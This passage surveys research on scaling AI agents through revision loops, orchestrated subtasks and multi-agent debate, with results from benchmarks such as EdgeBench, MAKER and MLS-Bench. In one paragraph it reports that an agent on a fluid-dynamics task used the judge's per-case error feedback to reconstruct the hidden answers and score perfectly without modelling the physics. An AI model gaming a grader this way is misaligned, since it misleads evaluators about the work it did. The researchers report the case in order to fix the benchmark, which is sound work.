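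*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that real agents gain from revision. This ByteDance benchmark has 134 long tasks in areas such as software, science and formal mathematics. An agent works for 12 hours or more and can submit its work repeatedly to a hidden judge, which returns feedback. On 17 of the tasks, the researchers compared one continuous 12-hour run of Claude Opus 4.8 with the best of six separate two-hour runs. The continuous run scored 43.0 on average, and the best of the separate runs scored 36.1. Both approaches took the same total time, but they did not necessarily use the same number of tokens or cost the same. The comparison also leaves out intermediate plans, such as two six-hour runs, which might have beaten both.

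There is less evidence about how often loops get stuck on an early mistake. *Operator Packages, Proposer Strength, and Construction-Family Plateaus in Office-Scale Verified Search* (Ono Filho, 2026) cites earlier work in which chains of model-written changes drifted towards a few similar solutions when there was no selection among them. Ono Filho tried to prevent this in a small program-search loop by rejecting duplicate solutions and listing the ones already found. Solutions became more varied on eight of nine problems, but this had almost no effect on the average score; variety helps only if some of the new starting points are good.

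### The Nemotron olympiad system

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, describe a revision loop for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. It uses no formal proof checker and no outside tools. Three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra do all the work: the released model, a version trained further on example proofs and judgments, and a version trained further by reinforcement learning. For each problem, the system goes through these steps:

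1. Generate: each version writes 16 proofs from each of eight prompts, making 384 proofs. The prompts suggest different strategies, such as proving lemmas first or looking for counterexamples.
2. Judge: the two further-trained versions each judge every proof eight times. A judgment gives 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal error, along with a written critique.
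3. Accept: the system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments give it 1. The search for that problem then ends after the current round.
4. Refine: if no proof passes, the system takes up to 16 of the highest-ranked proofs from all rounds so far and adds up to eight critiques to each. Each version of the model writes four revisions of each proof, which makes 192 new proofs to judge.
5. Fall back: if no proof has passed after eight rounds, the system submits the highest-ranked one.

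If proofs from more than one version pass, a final panel of 48 judgments chooses between them.

At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, the system scored 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for a gold medal. It got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two, for which the panel had accepted no proof by the time limit. Three of the four full-mark proofs came from the first round, so only one depended on refinement.

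Refinement helped more on a development set of 30 problems. The table gives the total score after each round, out of 210, as graded by a panel of three models from other companies. In every column except the last, a problem counts toward the score only if the system has accepted a proof of it by that round.

| Models in the loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 8 | With fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
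| Released version | 34 | 72 | 93 | 145 | 162 |
| Reinforcement-learning version | 47 | 82 | 109 | 152 | 180 |
| Version trained on examples | 70 | 98 | 112 | 147 | 165 |
| All three | 91 | 160 | 167 | 167 | 188 |

Part of this rise comes from the choice of problems. Moshkov and colleagues picked the set after a trial with the released version, and included ten "hard" problems that it had solved only in rounds three to eight. Later rounds also use more computation, so the table alone can't show that revising works better than generating more first attempts.

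In another experiment, they doubled the reinforcement-learning version's first-round attempts from 128 to 256, and the number of problems with an accepted proof rose from 13 to 14. When the same version was run in the revision loop, a second round of 128 revisions raised the number from 7 to 12. The two experiments used different acceptance rules, and the loop started lower and had more room to improve, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the critiques helped.

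Moshkov and colleagues tried more elaborate designs: refining from several different proofs at once, using new ranking rules, and adding a triage step that routed problems differently. Some of these sped up the early search, but none improved the final score. Aggressive triage could discard proofs that later revisions would have made correct.

### Why a false acceptance costs more

In this system, accepting a wrong proof ends the search for that problem. Rejecting a correct proof usually only delays the result, because the proof keeps its high average score and is likely to be refined in the next round. The system can also still submit it as the fallback. The designers therefore tolerated many false rejections to keep false acceptances very rare. This fits Iyengar's finding that a stricter pass mark suits a pipeline with more attempts.

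To check the rule, Moshkov and colleagues audited 300 proofs from the development set, including all 25 that the panel had accepted. A proof counted as correct if the outside jury gave it full marks.

| Judgments of 1 needed to pass | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The percentages imply that 123 of the 300 proofs were correct. The unanimous rule accepted 23 correct proofs and 2 wrong ones. Requiring only 14 of 16 votes would have accepted about 50 correct and 30 wrong, lowering the panel's precision from 92% to about 62%. The sample deliberately includes many difficult, high-scoring proofs, so these rates are useful for comparing the rules but not for estimating how often each would fail in ordinary use.

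Requiring unanimity helped because the two versions on the panel made partly different mistakes. With eight judgments per proof, the version trained on examples would have accepted eight wrong proofs on its own. The reinforcement-learning version rejected six of them. The released version gave the other two full marks in all eight of its judgments, so adding it to the panel would not have caught them. One of these two proofs had only a minor flaw, and the other claimed a best possible value that a counterexample refutes.

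The true false-acceptance rate may be higher than 1.1%, because the audit's jury also consists of models. At the IMO, the panel's scores and the jury's both implied a total of about 32 points, two more than the human graders awarded. The whole excess came from the two problems the system failed to solve, and Moshkov and colleagues attribute it to a blind spot the models share.

The search also continued after the contest. More than eight hours into the search, it found a better proof for one of the two failed problems, using about 610 million more tokens. A panel of mathematicians unofficially gave the proof 4 points out of 7. The result on the other problem did not improve.

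### AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve

Two Google DeepMind systems replace the panel of judges with a program. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. A neural network proposes the next steps, Lean rejects any that are invalid, and the system trains the network on the complete proofs. AlphaGo Zero used the same method, called expert iteration, for Go. On the hardest olympiad problems, AlphaProof also generated variants of each problem and trained on its proofs of them before returning to the original, so its weights changed while it worked on the task.

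AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 IMO, and AlphaGeometry 2, a companion system for geometry, solved a fourth. Together they finished one point below the gold-medal mark. Lean checked AlphaProof's proofs, so the search could not end with a convincing but incorrect proof, but people first had to translate the problems into Lean.

Moshkov and colleagues name several later systems that search for Lean proofs, including Seed-Prover and Goedel-Prover. Google's later work partly moved away from formal proofs. Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal level in 2025 with proofs in ordinary language. Aletheia, built on Deep Think in 2026, attempts research mathematics with separate generator, verifier and reviser agents.

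AlphaEvolve searches for programs. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which runs each candidate and returns a score. Language models propose changes to the code, and the system keeps a varied collection of high-scoring programs to include in later prompts. Its predecessor, FunSearch, evolved single functions and needed millions of samples. Ono Filho notes that AlphaEvolve evolves whole files with only thousands. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs when applied twice. A later system, ShinkaEvolve, reportedly achieved record-level results with about 150 samples.

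| System | What the model proposes | What checks it | What the system keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron olympiad system | Whole proofs in ordinary language | 16 judgments by two models | All proofs, with scores and critiques |
| AlphaProof | Steps of a Lean proof | Lean | Valid proofs and the network trained on them |
| AlphaEvolve | Changes to a program | An evaluator written for the task | A collection of high-scoring programs |

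An operator can raise the budget of all three systems without redesigning them. AlphaEvolve can also be used on any problem with an automatic score, including the design of a pipeline's own harness. But published systems like these tend to change the model and the loop together, so it is hard to tell which produced an improvement.

Ono Filho tested three additions to a simple revision loop: notes that the model writes about earlier attempts, a statement of the main obstacle, and the rejection of duplicates. On nine mathematical problems, a 30-billion-parameter model with these features closed an average of 64% of the gap between the starting solution and the best known one, compared with 44% without them. About half of the problems showed little or no gain, and the statistical evidence for an improvement is weak. When he gave the same loop to Claude Opus 5 on one of the problems, the features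 changed the result by at most 0.001.

The goal in that problem is to find a probability distribution that maximizes the chance that three random draws sum to less than twice a fourth. The best known probability is about 0.4007, and AlphaEvolve had reached 0.3890. The smaller model reached 0.3816 after 600 samples. Claude reached 0.3897 after about 100, then made no progress for 17 generations. A better model therefore helped more than several hundred extra samples, and it seemed to make the hand-designed features unnecessary. Sutton would predict this pattern, but the evidence comes from single runs on one problem.

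The loop may not have caused the plateau. Ono Filho later concluded that the record of 0.4007 is a limit for continuous distributions, but his evaluator accepted only distributions on a finite grid. The best solutions of this type that he could fit on the grid reached about 0.389. If he is right, more samples could not have closed the gap.

### Diminishing returns over twelve hours

Zhu and colleagues measured how quickly revision slows down across many tasks. They averaged each model's best score so far over all 134 EdgeBench tasks and fitted the curve

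S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid / t)^β)

- S(t) is the average best score after t hours.
- Smax is the ceiling that the curve approaches.
- tmid is the time at which the score reaches half of that ceiling.
- β sets how steeply the score rises when time is on a logarithmic scale.

For Claude Opus 4.8, the fitted values are roughly Smax = 55 points out of 100, tmid = 0.8 hours and β = 0.93. After one hour, the curve gives 55 / (1 + 0.8^0.93), or 30.3 points. After 12 hours it gives 50.9, close to the measured 51.3. The second hour adds about 8 points, while a second 12 hours would add about 2.

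Zhu and colleagues explain the shape by treating a task's score as many small units, such as tests to pass or facts to learn. Each unit that the agent completes makes related ones easier. If x is the share of the ceiling already reached, progress follows

dx / d(ln t) = βx(1 − x)

A plausible explanation for the S-shaped curve is that progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little is left. The curve's good fit is weak evidence for this explanation, because three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well. The typical error was 0.390 points for this curve and 0.404 for the worst of the other three, one of which also describes repeated independent attempts.

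The curve is still useful for deciding when to stop. Fits to the first 6.5 hours predicted scores over the remaining 5.5 hours to within about one point on average. These fits apply only to averages over many tasks. On single tasks, progress often came in jumps after long periods without improvement. In one run that reconstructed a gravitational-wave signal, only 27 of 224 submissions raised the best score by at least 0.1 points.

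The ceiling also depends on the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 31.0 after 12 hours, while Opus 4.8 reached 39.0 after two. Zhu and colleagues warn that Smax applies to the period they measured and may rise if longer runs lead to new kinds of progress.

### When visible scores rise and hidden scores fall

A loop can also reach a ceiling that its own scores don't show. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 140 tasks, each of which is to improve one component of a machine-learning system, such as an optimiser. Each task tests the agent's method in at least three settings, because a good method should work in several.

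On some of these tasks, the researchers ran OpenEvolve, a code-evolving program similar to AlphaEvolve, with Gemini 3.1 Pro proposing the changes. They gave the search feedback from two settings and hid the third. As the search continued, scores on the visible settings stayed level or rose while scores on the hidden setting fell, so the visible scores alone gave no reason to stop. The same thing happened on two tasks with a method that also trained the model on its results.

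This is the same over-optimisation that affects best-of-n, but a revision loop can over-optimise faster because it learns from each score. While building EdgeBench, Zhu and colleagues saw this happen in a fluid-dynamics task where the judge returned the size of the error on each hidden case. Over more than 400 submissions, the agent used the errors to work out the hidden answers and put them in a table. It scored a perfect 1.000 without modelling the fluid, while the best submission based on physics scored 0.165. The researchers revised or dropped such tasks, and limited the number of submissions and the detail of the feedback.

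Those limits have a cost, since detailed feedback also seems to be what helped GenCorrect keep improving on the informatics olympiad.

Revision doesn't always damage performance elsewhere. In the main MLS-Bench experiment, agents could run at most three tests before submitting. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 28.1 on its first test to 36.0 on its final submission, compared with 42.6 for the best human methods. For most models, the performance gap between ordinary settings and one chosen to be unlike them also shrank. With only three tests, an agent has few chances to fit its method to the quirks of a particular score. Lyu and colleagues conclude that longer searches need feedback from more varied settings. Their experiment also suggests keeping one setting out of the revision loop and stopping when its score begins to fall.

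## Dividing a task among orchestrated subtasks

An orchestrator splits a task, sends each part to a separate model call and combines the results, whereas best-of-n and most revision loops give each call the whole task. To compare five companies, for example, an orchestrator could have five calls each read one company's accounts and a sixth write the comparison.

This can help in three ways. The five calls can run at the same time. Each starts with a fresh context (the text a model reads before it answers), so figures from one company can't confuse the analysis of another. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a strict version of this separation, in which the model opens a new context for a subproblem, solves it there and returns only the answer. Finally, code or another model can check each part before it affects the rest. But later calls lose anything an earlier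 call doesn't pass on.

### How errors compound

If a task requires all of its s steps to succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pˢ. At 99.9% per step, a 1,000-step task succeeds about 37% of the time, and a million-step task essentially never succeeds.

Now suppose three calls attempt every step and the majority answer goes forward. If ε is the chance that one call is wrong, the vote fails with probability of at most

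3ε² − 2ε³

If three calls vote on each step and each call errs independently with probability ε = 0.001, the chance that at least two are wrong on a given step is about 3 in a million, and the 1,000-step task succeeds 99.7% of the time. The improvement depends on voting at every step. If three calls each attempted the whole task instead, at least two would be correct only 31% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt.

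These figures assume independent errors. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) notes that errors in real pipelines rarely are. In its example, a system works out the sales tax on a transaction in five steps, and a wrong classification can cause errors in the steps that determine the country, rate and exemptions. If each step is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, 59% of cases are fully correct. The figure rises to 90% if all the errors fall on the same difficult cases, and falls to 50% if no two errors fall on the same case.

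As with any majority vote, extra calls can't correct a step on which the model's most frequent answer is wrong.

### A million moves without an error

Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models could usually list all the moves for five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more disks.

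Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, describe a system called MAKER that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. It repeats four operations:

1. Ask: a call receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. It returns one move and the resulting position.
2. Discard: code throws away any response that is too long or has the wrong format, since the model is more likely to be confused in such cases.
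3. Vote: the system keeps sampling until one answer has three more votes than any other.
4. Continue: the winning position goes into the next prompt.

Suppose each call is right with probability p, and all its errors are the same wrong answer. The correct answer is then the first to lead by k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The table shows the resulting chance, in percent, of making every move in the 20-disk puzzle correctly.

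| Accuracy of one call | Lead of 1 | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 | Lead of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0 | 35 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |
| 99% | 0 | 0 | 34 | 98.9 | 100 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97.6 |

At 99.9% accuracy, raising the required lead by one vote lets the system handle a task about a thousand times longer with the same reliability. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps s, and the total number of model calls grows in proportion to s log s. MAKER needed at least three calls per move, or over three million in all.

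The size of each step matters much more. When one call makes many moves, two samples rarely agree on all of them, so the vote takes far longer to settle. Under Meyerson and colleagues' formula, assuming 99% accuracy per move and a 95% target success rate, making 100 moves per call would roughly double the cost of a million-move task. Making 1,000 moves per call would multiply the cost by about 17,000.

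Small steps also let Meyerson and colleagues use a cheap model, GPT-4.1 mini, which does not reason at length before answering. The reasoning model o3-mini made fewer errors, but its higher price per call would have added thousands of dollars to the cost.

The errors were not fully independent. With a looser length limit and code that repaired badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict. Discarding suspicious responses made this less common. One move still took 18 votes to settle. In the incorrect responses that Meyerson and colleagues published for it, the model misread a list of disks, treating the bottom disk on a peg as the top one. These responses chose the same illegal move but recorded different resulting positions, so they counted as different answers, which may have helped the correct answer win.

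Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The prompt supplied a strategy that reduces each move to a simple rule, and a short list of disks contains all the information the next call needs. Each position has one correct next move under the strategy, so code can count votes by looking for exact matches. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code could solve the puzzle and that they were testing the execution of a known plan. A system that also had to find the plan might not scale in the same way.

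### When a few steps are much harder

The approach depends heavily on the steps being equally easy, as a different puzzle shows. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested Checkers Jumping, in which two groups of n pieces swap places along a row by sliding and jumping. The puzzle takes only (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 168 when n is 12. The prompt again contained the best strategy.

Voting at every step, with the same required lead of three, solved the puzzle in 76% of runs at n = 11 and 16% at n = 12. Most moves were easy, but once n reached 12, o4-mini got a few of them wrong more than half the time. A larger lead would not help on those moves because the model usually gives the same wrong answer.

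Pushkin and Abbé got better results by giving the difficult steps more context. Their method first makes several calls for the next move. If the answers disagree, it requests sequences of eight moves, starting from the current and previous positions, and takes a vote on the next move. Looking ahead can expose a bad move that leads to a contradiction. The method raised the success rate at n = 12 from 16% to 56%.

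With GPT-5.2, step-by-step voting succeeded in 20% of runs at n = 13 and 100% at n = 14, even though the n = 14 puzzle is longer. Looking ahead succeeded in 100% of runs on both. Task length is therefore a poor guide to whether voting will work, because one hard step can do more harm than hundreds of easy ones. The hard steps also varied between models, so mixing models might help here, although the evidence for mixing them in ordinary votes is weak.

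In both puzzles, the designer knew in advance what counted as a step. For most tasks, someone has to decide how to divide the work, and the parts may need to share information that doesn't fit in a short list.

### The 260-configuration study

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested five ways of organising agents that browse documents, write code or use other tools:

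- A single agent works alone.
- Independent agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- In a centralised system, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised system, agents exchange messages and try to reach a consensus.
- A hybrid system has an orchestrator and also lets agents exchange some messages.

They ran these systems with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of system, model and benchmark. The table shows the single agent's average score and the relative change from using several agents.

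| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |

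The largest gain was on financial analysis, where the score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, and the largest loss was on planning, where it fell from 56.8% to 17.0%. The decentralised system did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). The average change across all benchmarks and multi-agent designs was −0.3%.

Kim and colleagues give an example of each extreme. To study a merger, one agent can search regulatory filings while others look at the news and the effects on operations. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials into place and crafts the wall. The centralised system assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory (which every agent could already see) to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting agent was necessary.

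Kim and colleagues conclude that multi-agent systems fail on tasks whose steps depend on one another. But each move in Towers of Hanoi also depends on the one before, and MAKER succeeded by dividing the puzzle completely. The results probably differ because MAKER's calls passed on the complete position using very few tokens, while the Minecraft agents used much of a limited token budget on messages. The centralised system averaged 27.7 turns per task and the single agent 7.2. If both used the reported average of 4,800 tokens per task, the centralised system had about 170 tokens per turn and the single agent had about 670.

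It is unclear how closely the budgets matched. Kim and colleagues say all systems used the same number of reasoning tokens. They also report that the single agent had about three to five times as many successes per token as the systems whose agents communicated, although average success rates were nearly equal. Both can be true only if the matched total leaves out some tokens, perhaps those in messages between agents. If so, the multi-agent systems used more computation, and their gains are less impressive than they seem.

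The independent agents did badly partly because nothing in their system compared their answers, so their results are not evidence against majority voting. Kim and colleagues also estimate that errors multiplied 17.2 times in this system, compared with 4.4 times in the centralised one. These estimates measure extra work in the agents' transcripts rather than the failure rate. The share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

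### The 45% threshold and the limits of prediction

Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This makes sense in principle, since a good agent leaves fewer errors to correct while coordination still uses up the budget. It would also mean that better models gradually remove the need for orchestration.

The averages in the table follow this rule only loosely. On office tasks, a single agent averaged 62.9%, and the decentralised system improved on that. On command-line tasks, a single agent averaged 34.4%, and the centralised system did much worse. Kim and colleagues attribute that loss to the small number of tools (two), but they also argue that coordination works worst when there are many tools. The office tasks, where the decentralised system did well, had the most tools (16).

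The 45% threshold comes from a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each factor contributes to the score. The threshold depends partly on the estimated effect of adding agents, but the true effect could plausibly be positive, negative or zero. The true threshold could therefore be quite different from 45%.

The evidence that a threshold exists weakens when the analysis accounts for the 260 results coming from only six benchmarks. Kim and colleagues still describe the threshold as their most robust finding, because the single agent's score remains a significant predictor. But that predictor's effect is positive, which shows only that several agents do well on the same tasks as one agent. The software and command-line benchmarks provide better support, as the rule was right for 94% of their 16 pairings of model and benchmark. However, each score in those pairings is based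 on only 20 tasks and has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

The full regression has 20 parameters and a cross-validated R² of 0.373, which means it explains about 37% of the variation in scores it was not fitted to. A four-parameter version, based on the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360, so the measurements of messages, overhead and errors add almost no predictive power. Of the four versions that Kim and colleagues compare, the full regression does worst on the Akaike criterion, which penalises extra parameters.

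The regression is more useful for ranking designs. It picked the best design in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a rule based only on the model's ability. But these cases came from the same six benchmarks used to fit the regression, and it predicted success rates poorly on a benchmark it had not been fitted to. A developer with a new kind of task would learn more from a small trial comparing a single agent with one or two designs that divide the task.

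Kim and colleagues also varied the number of agents from one to nine. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, but with the better Gemini 2.5 Pro, the decentralised system peaked with fewer agents. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling the team more than triples the turns. With a fixed budget, adding agents soon leaves each one too little for its own work.

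Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, measured token use by teams of one to 32 agents building web applications. Average use per agent was lowest at about eight agents, which they call the efficient size, but total use rose with every increase in team size. Since the customer pays for the total, eight agents are worth using only if they produce a better application or finish it sooner, and this measurement doesn't cover quality or speed.

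### Subtasks that the model chooses

A person wrote MAKER's subtasks, and in Kim and colleagues' study a person set the number of agents and which ones could communicate with each other. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, leave more of these decisions to the model. They store a long document as a variable in a programming environment, outside the model's context. The main model at first sees only basic information, such as the document's length and opening words. It then writes code to search the document, cut it into pieces and call a model on any piece. A single line of code can start thousands of calls, and their results stay in the environment until the main model needs them.

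The table compares GPT-5 alone with recursive systems that use GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5 mini for the extra calls. Each cell gives the score out of 100 and the average cost per task.

| System | Code questions | Web research | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 (–) | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Code but no extra calls | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
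| One level of calls | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Up to three levels | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

On web research, GPT-5 alone scored zero because the documents, at 6 to 11 million tokens, were too long for it to read. Storing them outside the context produced most of the improvement, and the extra calls added little. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0 when it could read the documents from a file.

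Extra calls helped more on OOLONG, where the answer depends on almost every line of a long text, and on OOLONG-Pairs, where it depends on almost every pair of lines. These texts fit in GPT-5's context, so the extra calls did more than get around a length limit. Without the extra calls, the main model often had to classify lines by keyword search when it should have read them.

Delegation can also make results worse. With Qwen3-Coder as the model, the score on code questions fell from 66.0 without extra calls to 56.0 with one level of calls and 44.0 with up to three. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model's frequent programming errors, which spread to the calls below. Costs are also hard to predict. The typical GPT-5 run was cheaper with recursion than without it, but a few runs in which the model had trouble finding an answer pushed the average cost above that of GPT-5 alone.

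A model that chooses its own subtasks can choose badly. On LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made up of linked subproblems, recursion raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6% but lowered its score on the mathematics problems from 26.0% to 5.6%. When Zhang and colleagues added hints on how to divide the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32.0% and the overall score to 65.6%. Human knowledge about decomposition therefore still raised a recent model's overall score by 15 points.

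Training may eventually replace such hints. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 1,000 examples of a larger model dividing tasks. Its recursive performance improved by a median of 28% on four benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, and it ran more than three times faster. The experiment was small, but it shows that a model can learn to divide work from examples without a person writing new rules for each domain.

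Meyerson and colleagues tried another approach on multiplication. Some model calls propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, others vote on the proposals, and the process repeats on the parts. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of six-digit ones. Because the system compares several divisions before choosing one, its orchestration counts as search. It has not yet been tested on dividing a task as open-ended as a merger analysis, where judging which plan is best is much harder.

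The research system that Anthropic described in 2025 also splits work among agents, but on open-ended questions. According to Kim and colleagues, Anthropic reported that agents use 15 times more tokens, but they don't say what the comparison is. At that rate, a system is worth its cost only if its answers are much better or the questions are valuable enough that the cost hardly matters.

The best division of labour between expensive and cheap models is also unsettled. Zhang and colleagues used the better model as the orchestrator and gave the subtasks to a cheaper one. Kim and colleagues found that, on web research, centralised teams did better when the stronger models were the workers rather than the orchestrators. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers scored 42%, compared with 32% when every agent used a strong model. These results come from one benchmark, but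 they suggest that a good plan can't make up for poor work on the subtasks.

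## Pipelines against simpler uses of the same budget

A system that makes many model calls may outperform a single call because of its structure, for instance if one agent corrects another's mistake. It may also do better because of the extra computation, which a simpler method could have used just as well. If five debating agents beat one agent that answers once, the result doesn't show whether the debate or the extra computation was responsible.

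### Separating compute from coordination

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's method, PACE, divides the total gain into two parts:

p_A − p_G = [f(B) − p_G] + [p_A − f(B)]

- p_A is the accuracy of the multi-agent system.
- p_G is the accuracy of one greedy pass, a single answer in which the model always picks its most probable next word.
- f(B) is the best accuracy that any method without communication could reach with the system's budget B.

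The first bracket is the gain from extra compute, and the second is the gain from coordination. Voting counts as a method without communication because no call takes another's output as input and a fixed rule combines the answers.

Nobody can measure f(B) directly, because it is the highest accuracy of all such methods. Researchers usually measure the accuracy of a vote instead. If the vote uses no more of the budget than the system does, f(B) is at least as high as the vote's accuracy, so the true gain from coordination is no larger than the measured gain.

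In the five-agent debates discussed earlier from *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), the debate appears to gain 4.5 points over a single run. But a vote over the opening answers gains about 7.6 points, so coordination lowered the debate's score by at least 3.1 points.

### The price of a debate in samples

To show that coordination helps, a researcher has to give the simpler method at least as many tokens as the debate. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds. In each round, every agent reads the question and writes an answer, which uses as many tokens as one independent sample, so the debate costs at least KT samples. From the second round on, each agent also reads the K − 1 answers that the others wrote in the previous round. If answers make up a share r of a sample's tokens and the prompt makes up the rest, the debate uses as many tokens as

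k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent samples. For five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, this is 10 + 1 × 5 × 4 × 0.5 = 20. A vote over five samples would use only a quarter of the debate's tokens, so losing to the debate would say little about coordination. A third round raises the cost to 35 samples, or to 52.5 if the agents reread every message from all earlier rounds.

The formula counts reading and writing equally, but providers charge much more for writing. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, as of September 2025. At those prices, with prompts and answers of 500 tokens each, the two-round debate costs $0.60, about as much as 13 samples. A vote over 20 samples would use as many tokens as the debate but cost 50% more.

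### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this accounting to nine published studies with 516 multi-agent configurations. Five of the studies reported both a greedy pass and a sampled baseline, which combines several independent answers, giving 318 pairs of comparisons. The multi-agent system beat the greedy pass in 123 of them, but in 53 of those it did not beat the sampled baseline. Most of these 53 leads over the greedy pass were small, and only 15 were clearly larger than chance.

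The other 70 systems kept their lead, but this doesn't prove that coordination helped, because some of the sampled baselines may have used fewer tokens. Across all comparisons with a sampled or budget-matched baseline, multi-agent systems were 4.2 points less accurate on average, but only 1.2 points less accurate in the two studies that explicitly matched a resource. In one study they were 2.0 points more accurate on average, but that study contributed only two configurations and did not match computation question by question.

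One author selected the nine studies behind these averages, five of them without a search protocol. Six of the nine are sceptical audits. More than half of the configurations come from four studies of debate, so the averages are weaker evidence about orchestrators that divide up a task. On the other hand, developers' own comparisons can be too favourable. One method in the data beat its developers' baselines by 8.9 points but was 2.4 points behind in a later audit.

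### Debate with irrelevant messages

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran his own test with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. In one version of the debate, he replaced each message from another agent with an answer to a different question, trimmed or repeated to the same length.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy pass | 40.8% | 1,172 |
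| Vote over 16 samples | 58.1% | 13,982 |
| Debate, five agents, three rounds | 56.7% | 19,571 |
| Debate with irrelevant messages | 55.0% | 19,144 |
| Mixture of agents, in which later calls merge earlier answers | 50.8% | 13,409 |

The gap between the vote and the debate is within the margin of error. But the debate with irrelevant messages was only 1.7 points less accurate than the real one, so little of the debate's 16-point gain over a greedy pass can have come from the content of the messages. Discussion also led to false agreement, with the debate ending in a unanimous wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

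A simple calculation shows how discussion can lower accuracy. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. Accuracy then moves towards a / (a + b). With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, this is 67%. A group that starts at 50% rises to 55% after one round, while a group that starts at 75% falls to 72.5%. Discussion can therefore make a better model less accurate even when the same rates of correction and error would help a weaker one.

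If a verifier allows 90% of changes to a right answer and only 10% of changes to a wrong one, accuracy in this example moves towards 95%. But a sampling method could use the same verifier, so a fair comparison has to include the verifier in both methods.

### Equal thinking tokens

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares a single agent with five multi-agent designs on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Each system had the same allowance of thinking tokens, which a model produces while reasoning before it answers. The single agent could use the whole allowance in one call, while the multi-agent designs divided it among their calls. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over four models and both sets of questions.

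| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential steps | Parallel subtasks | Parallel roles | Debate | Several answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
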